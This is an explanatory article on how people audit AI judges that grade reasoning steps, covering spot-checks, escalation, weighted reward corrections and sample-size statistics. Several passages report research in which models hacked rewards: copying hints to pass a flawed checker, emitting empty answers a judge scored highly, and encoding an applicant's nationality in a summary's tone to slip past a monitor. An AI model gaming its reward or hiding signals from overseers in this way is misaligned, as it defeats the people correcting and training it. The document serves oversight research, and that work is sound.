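# Human auditing and escalation for AI judges of reasoning steps

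## How AI judges grade reasoning and where people come in

An AI judge of reasoning steps is a language model that grades another model's written reasoning, one step at a time, in place of a person. Developers use these judges to train models on problems that take many steps to solve. The model writes out its reasoning, the judge marks each step as acceptable or unacceptable, and the training procedure turns those verdicts into a reward. Rewarded steps become more common in later answers. How well the model learns to reason therefore depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the human standard, meaning the verdicts that qualified people would give after proper review. People can check only a small part of the judge's work, so developers have to choose which part.

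### Rewarding steps instead of answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The simplest score is an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A process reward is a sum, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, with one term for each of the T steps, and each term depends on the problem and the steps so far. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that outcome rewards are easy to collect but don't show which step went wrong, while process rewards are more informative but harder to collect, and easier to exploit if the developer specifies them badly.

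Another weakness of outcome rewards is that a right answer can rest on wrong reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked a model how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model worked out six masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", which makes no sense, and doubled the number to get the right answer, 12. When they rewarded a model for final answers alone, human annotators found a faulty step in 19.8 percent of its right-answer solutions. The figure was 11.4 percent for a model that had learned to imitate worked solutions by people, although the two models got nearly the same share of answers wrong. These estimates are noisy because annotators often disagreed.

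People could in principle grade every step, but training constantly needs new grades because the model keeps writing new solutions. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), human labellers produced about 800,000 step labels, which covered only 75,000 solutions. In a small experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), the model generated 256 answers for every training update. If each answer had 20 steps, people would have to grade 5,120 steps before the next update.

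Some AI judges output a score for each reasoning step directly, while others write a short critique first and derive the score from it (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Process Reward Models*). A general-purpose model with a written rubric can also act as a judge. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), the judge checks whether the facts of a case support each factor that the model being graded cites, and its score forms part of the reward.

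*Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) describes a judge, GPT-5.6, that received a mathematics problem, the reasoning so far and one candidate next step. It graded the step's validity on three levels and its progress towards a solution on four, then gave an overall label with a short justification. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of these verdicts, half of them positive and half negative, and both students accepted 86.5 percent. They could see the judge's justifications, which probably made them more likely to agree than if they had graded the steps independently. The researchers used the labels to steer a model's internal activity, so no model was trained to get high grades from the judge.

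### A correct step and an endorsed step

A human standard can be based on whether a step is correct. Suppose a model has reached 5x = 6x − 14 and concludes that x = 14. Anyone who knows school algebra can confirm this, whatever they think of the method, and so can a computer program.

A standard can also include whether people endorse the method. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of artificial loan applications in which the applicant's nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. People would reject a step that reasons from nationality, even though it would always give the right decision, because the task was to decide without regard to nationality.

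The safety argument for step rewards depends on people endorsing the steps. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun, gives an early version. Any measure of outcomes is a proxy for what people want, and a capable enough system will find ways to score well on it without delivering what they want. If people judge the steps instead, there is no outcome measure to game, and training can extend to tasks such as long-range policy, where outcomes take decades to appear. Uesato and colleagues add that training an assistant on users' total satisfaction can favour actions that shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the reward for each action depends only on an evaluation of that action, later changes in users' preferences don't increase it.

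Farquhar and colleagues turned the argument into a training method. Each step earns an immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, and later outcomes don't affect that step's reward. They tested the method on the loan task, where the model first had to summarise an application without the nationality and then decide from the summary alone. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality found almost nothing. Under the new method, nationality had no effect on the decisions. When the researchers instead based approval on the decision a frozen model made from each summary, the hidden signal returned.

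That last result shows why the safety argument cannot rest on grading steps for correctness. Many automatic methods label a step by whether it tends to lead to the right answer, so the label again measures outcomes, and Farquhar and colleagues rule out such labels as a source of approval. They do allow an AI approver that works from written principles. The model then learns to write what the judge approves, so the safety argument also depends on how closely the judge's approval matches what people would approve. If the two diverge, the method has no outcome signal to reveal it.

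Even a faithful judge can miss problems in a model's reasoning. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, describes a setup in which people audit a small fraction of proposed steps before anyone carries them out, and the model is trained only on the results of those audits. He concedes that this trains the model to propose steps that look better to people than they are, though he expects careful audits to limit the effect. He also objects that hidden computation produces each written step, so a reviewer who approves a step has not seen how the model arrived at it. The method of Farquhar and colleagues removes only the incentive for schemes that need several steps, so the model is still rewarded for a single bad step that the judge wrongly accepts.

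Much of this difficulty is hard to see in mathematics, where step judges are usually tested, because a bad step there usually makes the answer wrong too. Uesato and colleagues warn that correct steps and correct answers will diverge more in other domains. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) lists as an open question whether supervising steps in mathematics carries over to finding errors in medicine, law or biology.

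### Spot-checks, escalation and drift tests

Human effort can go into three instruments, and each answers a different question.

A developer can use spot-checks to learn how often the judge errs. The developer draws verdicts at random, with a known probability, and people grade the same reasoning steps. Because the sample is random, its error rate is a fair estimate of the judge's overall error rate. The audit rate is the share of verdicts that people check. Spot-checks directly correct few of the judge's mistakes. At an audit rate of 1 percent, about 99 percent of the mistakes remain uncorrected.

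Escalation sends doubtful verdicts to a person, who decides whether to overturn them. A verdict may be marked as doubtful because the judge had low confidence or disagreed with another judge, for example. Zheng and colleagues describe ActPRM, a system that asks human annotators for step labels only where the automatic signals are uncertain. Escalation has people review the verdicts they are most likely to change. But these cases are unusual by design, so people can learn little from them about the judge's overall error rate, and a wrong verdict that raises no signal is never escalated.

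A drift test shows whether the judge's grades still match people's as well as they once did. The developer can have the judge regrade an anchor set, which is a fixed set of human-labeled steps, or can compare this month's spot-checks with last month's. The match can worsen even if nobody changes the judge, because the model under training starts to write different steps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, cites a grader that caught 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a stronger one.

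All three need people, or at least some standard outside the judge. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls it circular to train a model on one judge's rewards and then measure its progress with a judge from the same family. It recommends several alternatives, including a held-out set of human grades.

### An example with 200,000 verdicts

Suppose a developer has 10,000 solutions of 20 steps each. The judge issues 200,000 step verdicts, accepting 180,000 steps and rejecting 20,000. If a person needs one minute per step, a full review would take about 3,300 hours, or about 20 months of full-time work for one reviewer. At an audit rate of 1 percent, the reviewer would check 2,000 verdicts in about 33 hours.

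The judge makes a false acceptance when it accepts a step that the human standard rejects, and a false rejection when it rejects a step that the human standard accepts. The judge's own totals don't show how many of either error it made, so the table uses invented numbers for those figures.

| | People would accept | People would reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 171,000 | 9,000 | 180,000 |
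| Judge rejects | 2,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 173,000 | 27,000 | 200,000 |

This judge agrees with people on 94.5 percent of steps, and only 5 percent of the steps it accepts are bad. But it also accepts 9,000 of the 27,000 bad steps, or a third. A developer who sees only the agreement rate will overestimate the judge. Researchers who study graders usually report the last figure, the share of bad items accepted, as the "false positive rate".

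Gupta and Joshi find that AI judges lean towards accepting answers. They cite one that passed 33.6 percent of wrong mathematics answers and failed 16.2 percent of right ones. Another grader in their review leaned the other way, passing just 2 percent of wrong answers and failing 39.2 percent of right ones.

### Why false acceptance matters more in a reward

When a judge is used only to measure quality, false rejections and false acceptances may do about equal harm. When its grades are used as rewards in training, false acceptances do more. A false rejection withholds the reward from a good step, so the model loses some useful signal, but other good steps are still rewarded. A false acceptance rewards a bad step, so training makes similar steps more common and the judge has more of them to wrongly accept.

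How much damage a judge's errors do depends on whether they have a pattern. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed random errors. They define J as 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate, which is the share of good items that the judge rejects. The judge in the table has a J of about 1 − 0.33 − 0.01 = 0.66. They predict that a model trained with a judge whose J is above zero still learns the right behaviour, only more slowly. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. Their experiments on programming tasks supported the predicted boundary at zero.

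Real judges, though, tend to err in patterns, which a model can learn. Egashira and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic using a checker with specific flaws built in. When the checker rejected right answers in a certain format, the models dropped the format and caught up. When it accepted wrong answers that came close, learning stalled because after about 50 updates nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass. They also had the checker accept any answer containing a chosen word. With one word, the models levelled off below their potential, and with another, their accuracy fell almost to zero because they picked up a habit along with the word that ruined their arithmetic. Accuracy could collapse even when the false positive rate started very low.

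Those checkers graded final answers, but there is also some direct evidence on step judges. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), researchers trained a model using only a step judge's rewards. Around the thirtieth iteration, the model began giving empty or nearly empty answers, and the judge kept scoring them highly.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied both error rates between 5 and 50 percent while training a model to write code. A false negative rate of 50 percent with a false positive rate of 5 percent gave a peak score of 0.896, and swapping the two rates gave 0.878. The researchers concluded that such differences don't establish a general preference for either error. But they injected the errors at random, so the model had no pattern to learn. The case for worrying more about false acceptance therefore rests on errors that the model can learn to reproduce,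 and Gupta and Joshi reach much the same view across their 58 studies. So for a developer, a low false acceptance rate at the start of training is weak reassurance, and the errors to look for are among the 180,000 steps the judge has already passed.

### Where the evidence comes from

There are four kinds of evidence on how well people can oversee an AI judge. Statistical theory is used to calculate what a given number of checks can establish. In replays, researchers use data that people have already labelled to calculate what a scheme would have caught. In experiments, they give human reviewers doubtful cases and measure whether the final verdicts improve. Records of systems in use show what reviewers did under ordinary working conditions.

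Much of this work concerns judges that predict which of two answers people prefer, check facts or grade pieces of text. Unlike those items, a reasoning step depends on the steps before it, so a reviewer may have to read 14 earlier steps to grade step 15. One early mistake can also make many later verdicts wrong together.

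## What a random human check does to the training reward

Spot-checks directly correct few of a judge's mistakes, but a developer can still cancel the average reward that all the mistakes produce by giving each check enough weight in training. That weight makes the reward very noisy.

### The human in the counterfactual loop

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of this idea in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an article on the website Arbital. The article is about autonomous systems that trade assets or operate heavy machinery, where a person can't approve every decision. Each time such a system needs human feedback, it flips a coin that has a tiny chance of landing heads. Christiano's figure is 0.001 percent, which would send about 2 of the 200,000 step verdicts in the earlier example to a person. On heads, a person reviews the case and may take far longer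 than the decision took. Either way, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say.

Christiano gives two reasons to keep the probability of a human check above zero. First, reviewers who are never consulted may forget their job. He thinks preventing this takes little reviewing, since one person could oversee thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day. Second, the system needs human answers to learn from. A capable system could manage with few because it can predict the obvious ones. For example, it can predict that someone who asks for care with some boxes will object to a plan that drops them. A weak system may have to consult people regularly.

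The scheme assumes that the system cannot predict the coin flip. If it could, it might match human verdicts only in the cases that people were going to check. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano applies the same reasoning to ordinary machine learning, where people label a random subset of cases drawn after the system has acted. If the system can't predict the draw, checked and unchecked cases cannot differ noticeably, so good behaviour on the checked cases implies good behaviour on the rest. A developer who trains on step verdicts can easily meet this condition by drawing the sample after the judge has graded the steps. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a later restatement, adds that the system's output must not influence the human label. A reviewer who reads the judge's justification before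 grading breaks that condition.

An AI judge is a predictor of this kind, and Christiano would use the human answers to improve its predictions. A developer can also leave the judge unchanged and use the human answers directly in the reward.

### Why replacing the verdict does little

Let J be the judge's verdict on a step and Y a person's verdict on the same step, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Let p be the audit rate. The obvious scheme uses J as the reward normally and Y when a person has checked, so the average reward is (1 − p)J + pY. For a false acceptance, J is 1 and Y is 0, so at p = 1 percent the bad step still receives 0.99 on average, compared with 1 for a good step. If the bad step is easier to write, a difference of 0.01 will do little to discourage it.

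*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) uses this kind of replacement, but without a random draw. A fast evaluator grades each attempted proof, and a verdict from the proof-checking program Lean replaces that grade if it arrives in time. The system cancels unfinished checks and never revises a reward afterwards, so any evaluator error that Lean doesn't catch in time stays in the reward.

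Replacement can work when checks are very frequent. Gupta and Joshi describe how Egashira and colleagues replaced a flawed checker with a perfect one at intervals. When they used the perfect checker on every tenth training update, models that would have levelled off still improved, but later. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it on every second update, and even then the models kept producing the feature that fooled the flawed checker. In the example with 200,000 steps, people would need about 1,700 hours to supply half of all verdicts.

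### A correction that makes the average right

The alternative is to give each check more weight the rarer checks are. Let R be 1 when a person checks the step and 0 otherwise, and set the reward to

J + (R/p)(Y − J).

Since R equals 1 with probability p, R/p averages 1. The reward therefore averages J + (Y − J), which is Y. The judge's errors don't affect this average, whether they are random or follow a pattern. The developer only needs to know each step's probability of a check and keep it above zero. At an audit rate of 1 percent, the rewards are as follows.

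| Judge | Person | Reward if unchecked | Reward if checked | Average with correction | Average with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Would accept | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accepts | Would reject | 1 | −99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Rejects | Would accept | 0 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Rejects | Would reject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A falsely accepted step earns 1 in 99 percent of cases and −99 in the remaining 1 percent, so its average reward is 0.99 − 0.99 = 0. For accepted steps, the formula is equivalent to using the judge's verdict as the reward, with a penalty of 99 for each false acceptance that a person catches. In general, the penalty is (1 − p)/p, where p is the audit rate. A smaller penalty still helps, but proportionally less. At the same audit rate, a penalty of 10 puts the average reward for a bad step 0.11 below that for a good one, while a penalty of 99 puts it a full point below.

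The earlier example had 9,000 false acceptances and 2,000 false rejections. Checking 1 percent of all verdicts would catch about 90 of the false acceptances. At −99 points each, these would offset the 8,910 points from the false acceptances that weren't checked. The check would also catch about 20 false rejections, which would receive 100 points each, or 2,000 in total. Adding the 171,000 points for good steps that the judge accepted gives 173,000, the number of steps that people would accept.

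*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice of correcting predictions with a few trusted labels to survey sampling in the 1970s and research on missing data in the 1990s.

A developer could instead use human checks to estimate the judge's two error rates and then adjust every update for them. This assumes the errors are random among good items and among bad ones. In one case that Gupta and Joshi review, the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, and this kind of adjustment failed even when it used the true error rates.

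### How noisy the corrected reward is

The reward for a falsely accepted step averages 0, as it should, but individual rewards vary widely, with a standard deviation of √(0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 99²), or about 9.95. The next table shows how the penalty and the noise grow as human effort falls, again for 200,000 verdicts at one minute each.

| Audit rate | Hours of review | Penalty per false acceptance caught | Standard deviation |
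|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 833 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 333 | 9 | 3 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 9.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.03 | 99,999 | 316 |

Christiano's 0.001 percent may be enough to keep a good predictor honest, but as an audit rate for this correction it is hopeless.

Averaging over many steps reduces the noise, and only disagreements between the judge and the person add to it. The judge in the example is wrong on 5.5 percent of steps. If a person checks 1 percent of steps, a developer would need about 48 times as many steps to estimate the average reward as precisely as full human review would, so human effort would fall only by about half. If the judge were wrong on 0.5 percent of steps, effort would fall by about 95 percent. The correction therefore saves the most human effort when the judge is already accurate. Xia and colleagues reach a similar result for preference labels, where the term for human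 data in their error bound shrinks as the AI and human labels agree more often.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each reasoning step with the rewards that come after it, so a penalty of 99 on step 15 also counts against the 14 steps before it, including the good ones. In Farquhar and colleagues' method, later outcomes don't affect a step's reward, so the penalty would count only against step 15.

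Standard training code can also undo the correction. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight attempts earn 1 and the eighth earns −99. After rescaling, the seven have about 0.38 each and the eighth has −2.65. The rescaled rewards would be the same if the eighth had earned 0, so the extra penalty has no effect. Gupta and Joshi note that existing corrections for known error rates come after this rescaling, which would otherwise cancel them.

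Clipping does similar damage. *RLPR* (2025), a training method that rewards a model according to the probability it gives the reference answer, clips rewards to between 0 and 1 for stability. Those limits would turn −99 into 0 and 100 into 1, which is the same as plain replacement, so a false acceptance would again earn 0.99 on average.

A developer can reduce noise while keeping the average reward correct by giving the judge's verdict less weight. The reward becomes λJ + (R/p)(Y − λJ), where the developer sets the weight λ before the draw. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) tunes similar weights to rank language models from AI and human verdicts. In its simulations, the weight was near 1 for a perfect judge and near 0 for an uninformative one. The goal there was to estimate rankings, however, and a training run would have to set λ while the model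 keeps changing.

### Errors that checks miss

The reward is correct on average over many possible draws of the audit sample, but a training run gets only one draw. Suppose a certain kind of bad step appears 50 times among the 200,000 verdicts. At an audit rate of 1 percent, there is a 61 percent chance that the audit misses all 50 and they all earn full reward. If the model learns to produce this step and does so 1,000 times, the chance of missing every instance drops to about 1 in 23,000. The correction therefore eventually responds to an error that the model exploits, but often only after training has begun to reinforce it, which is too late if the step does serious harm the first time.

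Some errors may have no chance of being checked, for instance if reviewers skip solutions that are very long or in languages they can't read. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the guarantee doesn't cover such cases. In their simulations of a simple learning problem, only a fixed set of responses could be audited. When that set contained only a small share of the bad responses, bad responses remained common at the end of training.

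The derivation also treats the reviewer's verdict as the human standard. If reviewers miss 20 percent of the false acceptances they check, a falsely accepted step earns 0.2 on average, and a bad step that both the judge and the reviewer reliably accept earns the full 1. Reviewers can also be too strict. In the example, they would check about 1,710 good steps that the judge accepted. If they wrongly rejected 2 percent of those, 34 good steps would receive −99 alongside the 90 bad ones, so more than a quarter of the penalties would fall on good steps.

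A model still has an incentive to fool a strong reviewer. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers trained models against judges that reason before grading. The models' outputs fooled the stronger "gold" judge, which the researchers used as their reference, and won 89.6 percent of comparisons on a creative writing test. The gold judge was also an AI, so the result does not show how well people would have judged the outputs. Christiano's project summary, the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), lists as an open problem how people can oversee work too complex for them to reason about unaided.

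### Experiments with sparse corrections

Moya and colleagues provide the closest test of the corrected reward. They first prove that a training record containing only the judge's verdicts cannot reveal false acceptances, because the record would look the same whether or not some accepted answers were wrong.

The researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to convert six digits into twelve by a set of rules. A flawed checker looked only at the last two digits of each answer. Each prompt contained a hint that was correct only in those two digits, so the model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of answers, up from 69.5 percent, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. When the researchers audited accepted answers at random and weighted each audit by 1/p, the model finished with 94 to 98 percent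 correct. Auditing 25 percent of accepted answers worked about as well as auditing all of them, and in one version of the method it took only about 72 audits per run.

This is good evidence that random audits can reverse reward hacking, but it comes from favourable conditions. The audit labels were exact and automatic, and they applied to final answers. Audits found the error at once because 39 percent of answers exploited it before reinforcement learning began. The researchers also rescaled each correction to roughly the size of the ordinary training update, which cancels the factor 1/p, so the runs didn't test whether training can withstand a penalty as large as 99. At an audit rate of 1 percent, a run of that length would have had about three audits.

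Xia and colleagues applied a related correction to preference labels, where a judge picks the better of two answers. In their summarisation test, the trusted labels came from another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which stood in for people. The AI judge agreed with these labels 63.1 percent of the time. With trusted labels for 20 percent of the data, the corrected method won 74.6 percent of comparisons with reference summaries. Mixing the two kinds of label without correction won 71.8 percent, and using only trusted labels won 81.6 percent. The correction still helped when only 5 percent of the data had trusted labels. A second version of the method was less reliable. With 30 percent trusted labels, it did worse than mixing according to one of the two AI evaluators, by 63.5 to 68.8 percent.

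Other work casts doubt on random selection. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of models that learn from their own majority answers. In that study, true labels for 20 percent of problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose the problems at random. *RLTHF* (2025) also directs human annotators to selected preference labels. With targeting, though, the developer can apply the 1/p correction only if they know each item's chance of selection.

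No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a model on a step judge's rewards with random, weighted human corrections. The argument for the method at audit rates near 1 percent is still based on the arithmetic.

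## How many human checks are needed, and on which steps

Measuring how often the judge errs can take far fewer human checks than correcting the reward, which can take thousands. The number of checks needed to measure errors depends mainly on how rare an error the developer wants to rule out, and very little on how many verdicts the judge has issued.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose people check 300 of the 180,000 accepted steps in the running example, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong. If a share q of the accepted steps were bad, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. That is about 5 percent for q = 1 percent and smaller for any larger q, so the developer can be 95 percent confident that at most about 1 percent of accepted steps are bad. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact number of clean checks needed for the 1 percent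 limit as 299 and traces the method to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the share of bad steps at 95 percent confidence is 3 divided by the number of clean checks.

A limit of 1 percent still allows up to 1,800 bad steps. If errors are independent, up to 18 percent of the 20-step solutions in which the judge accepts every step could contain a bad step, because 1 − 0.99²⁰ is about 0.18. To lower the limit tenfold, people have to check ten times as many steps. The table assumes one minute per check.

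| Clean checks | Hours of review | Limit on the share of bad steps | Bad steps among 180,000 | Accepted 20-step solutions with a bad step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8 | 5.8% | 10,500 | 70% |
| 300 | 5 | 1% | 1,800 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 17 | 0.3% | 540 | 6% |
| 3,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 180 | 2% |

The judge in the example would fail this test. Because 5 percent of its accepted steps are bad, people would find about 15 bad steps in a sample of 300, and a sample with no bad steps would occur about twice in ten million tries. After finding 15, the developer could estimate that between 3.1 and 8.1 percent of accepted steps are bad, or 5,500 to 14,600 steps.

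That range comes from the Wilson interval formula. The textbook margin of error, 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n), shrinks to zero when a sample of n checks contains no errors, so 300 checks without an error would give an estimated error rate of zero with no uncertainty. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) compared such formulas in simulations and found the textbook one among the least accurate, while the Wilson interval and the exact Clopper-Pearson interval did better.

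Showing that one judge is better than another takes more checks than ruling out a given error rate. Kaur calculates that a developer needs 458 checks that find no errors before such a run is ten times as likely with a judge whose error rate is 0.5 percent as with one whose rate is 1 percent. Kaur was writing about tests that try to provoke harmful outputs, but the same arithmetic applies to any independent yes-or-no checks.

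All these figures assume that the developer fixes the number of checks in advance. A developer who watches the results and stops when they look good will be wrong more than 5 percent of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses intervals that stay valid whenever the developer stops. In its simulation with about 2,000 human labels, such an interval was 0.054 wide, compared with 0.034 for one calculated once at the end. Since width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, a developer who wants the freedom to stop early needs about 2.5 times as many labels to get the same width.

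### Why the number matters more than the percentage

If people check a sample of 300 accepted steps and find no errors, the upper limit on the share of bad steps is almost the same whether the sample came from 180,000 steps or 18 million. The chance that a sample contains no bad steps depends on their share of the total, so the size of the total matters only when people check a large part of it.

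An audit rate by itself is therefore a poor guide to precision. One percent of 180,000 accepted steps is 1,800 checks, and if all are clean, the upper limit on the share of bad steps is 0.17 percent. But a developer may want to know the judge's error rate in each training update. For the update of 5,120 steps mentioned earlier, the same 1 percent gives only 51 checks. Even if all 51 were accepted steps and clean, up to 5.7 percent of accepted steps could be bad. To bring the limit down to 1 percent in every update, people would have to check about 300 steps each time, or about 6 percent of the update. The developer can pool checks from many updates, but only by assuming that the error rate stayed the same while the model changed.

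Setting a separate limit for each subgroup also multiplies the number of checks. A 1 percent limit on the error rate in each of ten school subjects takes 3,000 checks that find no errors, compared with 300 for a single overall limit.

Some error rates are also estimated from only part of the checked sample. The example judge accepts a third of all bad steps. To estimate that share, a developer needs bad steps the judge rejected as well as ones it accepted, so the sample has to come from all verdicts. Of 2,000 random verdicts, only about 270 would concern steps that people reject. The estimate uses only those 270, so its margin of error is about 5.6 percentage points either way. Anglin gives a similar case, in which 300 of 2,000 texts have the feature of interest and the classifier's detection rate is estimated from those 300.

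### Twenty steps from one solution

The calculations so far treat every check as independent, but checks on steps from the same solution are correlated, because one early mistake can make many later verdicts wrong. After finding the judge right on 19 steps of a solution, a reviewer learns less about the judge's accuracy by checking the twentieth than by checking a step from a new solution.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, here called c. It is 0 if errors are no more alike within a solution than across solutions, and 1 if the judge is always right on every step of a solution or wrong on every step. When people check m steps from each solution, the design effect is

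1 + (m − 1)c.

Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent checks that would be equally informative.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected a cluster of 20 answers for each of 120 prompts. The intraclass correlation was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones.

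If errors on steps from the same solution were correlated to the same degree, 300 checks from 15 complete solutions would be worth about 51 independent checks. Finding no errors would then put the upper limit on the error rate at about 5.7 percent instead of 1 percent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that with perfect correlation, each cluster (here, a solution) counts as a single observation. In that case, the 300 checks would be worth 15, and the limit would rise to 18 percent. Anglin adds that intervals are accurate only if they also allow for the small number of clusters, so using the effective sample size alone is not enough.

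Spreading the checks over many solutions adds reading time, because a reviewer who grades one random step of a 20-step solution has to read 9.5 earlier steps on average. If reading a step takes as long as grading it, 300 checks in 300 different solutions take about 52 hours, compared with 5 hours for the grading alone. In the same 52 hours, the reviewer could grade about 157 complete solutions, or 3,150 steps, which would be equivalent to about 530 independent checks if c is 0.258. Under these assumptions, grading complete solutions is the better use of time whenever c is below 0.5. If reading takes only a quarter as long as grading, that threshold falls to 0.125. A developer can estimate c from a pilot with a few dozen complete solutions before choosing.

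Grading complete solutions also gives a direct upper limit on the share of solutions that are flawed. If people check 300 solutions in which the judge accepted every step and find no bad step, at most about 1 percent of such solutions are flawed, no matter how the errors cluster. That takes 6,000 step checks, or 100 hours. Getting the same limit by checking individual steps would take about as many checks, and the developer would also have to assume that errors are independent.

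### Correcting the judge's scores with a human sample

A developer may also want to know what share of all steps people would accept, for example to see whether the model is improving. The judge's own acceptance rate is biased, and a human sample alone is imprecise. A two-stage estimator combines the two. The judge grades all N steps, people grade a random n of them, and the estimate is

(average of J over all steps) + (average of Y − J over the checked steps),

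where J is the judge's verdict and Y the human one. This is the correction from the training reward, applied to an average instead of to single steps.

In the example, the judge accepts 90 percent of steps. With the 90 false acceptances and 20 false rejections expected among 2,000 random checks, Y − J averages (20 − 90)/2,000, or −3.5 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's 90 percent gives a corrected estimate of 86.5 percent, the true share in the example. Its margin of error is about 1 percentage point, compared with 1.5 points for the 2,000 human verdicts alone. Many researchers now call this approach prediction-powered inference.

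Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses a closely related estimator to calculate how many human labels a study needs. Let n₀ be the number that would give the desired precision without a judge, p the audit rate, and ρ the correlation between the human scores and those predicted from the judge. The design with a judge is equally precise when

N/n₀ = 1 + ((1 − p)/p)(1 − ρ²).

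The 1 represents the uncertainty that would remain if people graded all N items, and the other term is what the judge's errors add. Solving for the number of human labels, n = pN, gives

n = n₀(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²n₀/N).

In Kim's example, an investigator wants the precision that n₀ = 200 human labels would give, and estimates ρ² at 0.7 from earlier data. With 2,000 judge scores, the formula gives 60/0.93, so 65 human labels are enough. As the number of judge scores N grows, the number of human labels needed falls towards a floor of n₀(1 − ρ²), here 60, so even millions more judge scores would save at most five more human labels.

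The precision of 200 labels is also modest, with a margin of almost 5 percentage points either way for the steps in the running example. The plan depends on the estimate of ρ², which Kim warns can be too high if the pilot is small or unrepresentative. If ρ² were really 0.5, the 65 labels would give the precision of about 126 labels instead of the planned 200.

This saving does not apply when the goal is to limit false acceptances. A judge that outputs only yes or no gives every accepted step the same verdict, so its verdicts can't help predict which of those steps people would reject. ρ is then zero, and the developer needs all n₀ labels. The judge can help only if it also gives a confidence score that tends to be lower for bad steps.

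### Why a judge often saves no more than half

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit on how many human labels a judge can save when both people and the judge give yes-or-no scores. With uniform sampling, no unbiased method that combines the two sets of scores can make each human label worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets. They also proved that if the judge agrees with the human standard at least half the time, but no more often than the model gets its task right, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can save at most half of the human labels.

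Kim's example exceeds this limit with a factor of 3.3 (200 labels divided by the floor of 60), which is possible only if the judge is better than the model. Both results rest on the same formula, but Kim assumes ρ² = 0.7, while Dorner and colleagues show when a value that high is impossible. They also extend the limit to judges that are better than the model. If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the model, with ε no greater than 1, each human label can be worth at most 2/ε labels. To reach 3.3, the judge can make at most 60 percent as many errors as the model.

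The running example meets that condition. The model writes bad steps 13.5 percent of the time and the judge errs on 5.5 percent, so ε is about 0.41 and the ceiling is about 4.9. Each label is actually worth much less, about 2.3, because ρ² is 0.56. If training cut the model's bad steps to 5.5 percent and the judge didn't improve, the ceiling would drop to 2. Successful training therefore tends to make the same judge less useful for measuring the model.

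Dorner and colleagues tested their limit using multiple-choice exam questions and comparisons of chatbot answers. With yes-or-no scores, the savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. They acknowledge that larger savings are possible where grading is much easier than doing the task. This may be true of some reasoning steps, such as a line of algebra that is hard to think of but easy to check.

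Their results also show that a high agreement rate does not guarantee any saving in human labels. In the example, a judge that accepted every step would agree with people 86.5 percent of the time but save no labels.

Tests on other grading tasks mostly found that judge labels saved little human labeling. *The RAT* (2026) evaluated systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Adding 5,000 judge labels to 200 human ones narrowed the confidence interval from 0.094 to 0.080, about as much as 75 more human labels would have. The researchers attributed the small gain to the judge's high false positive rate.

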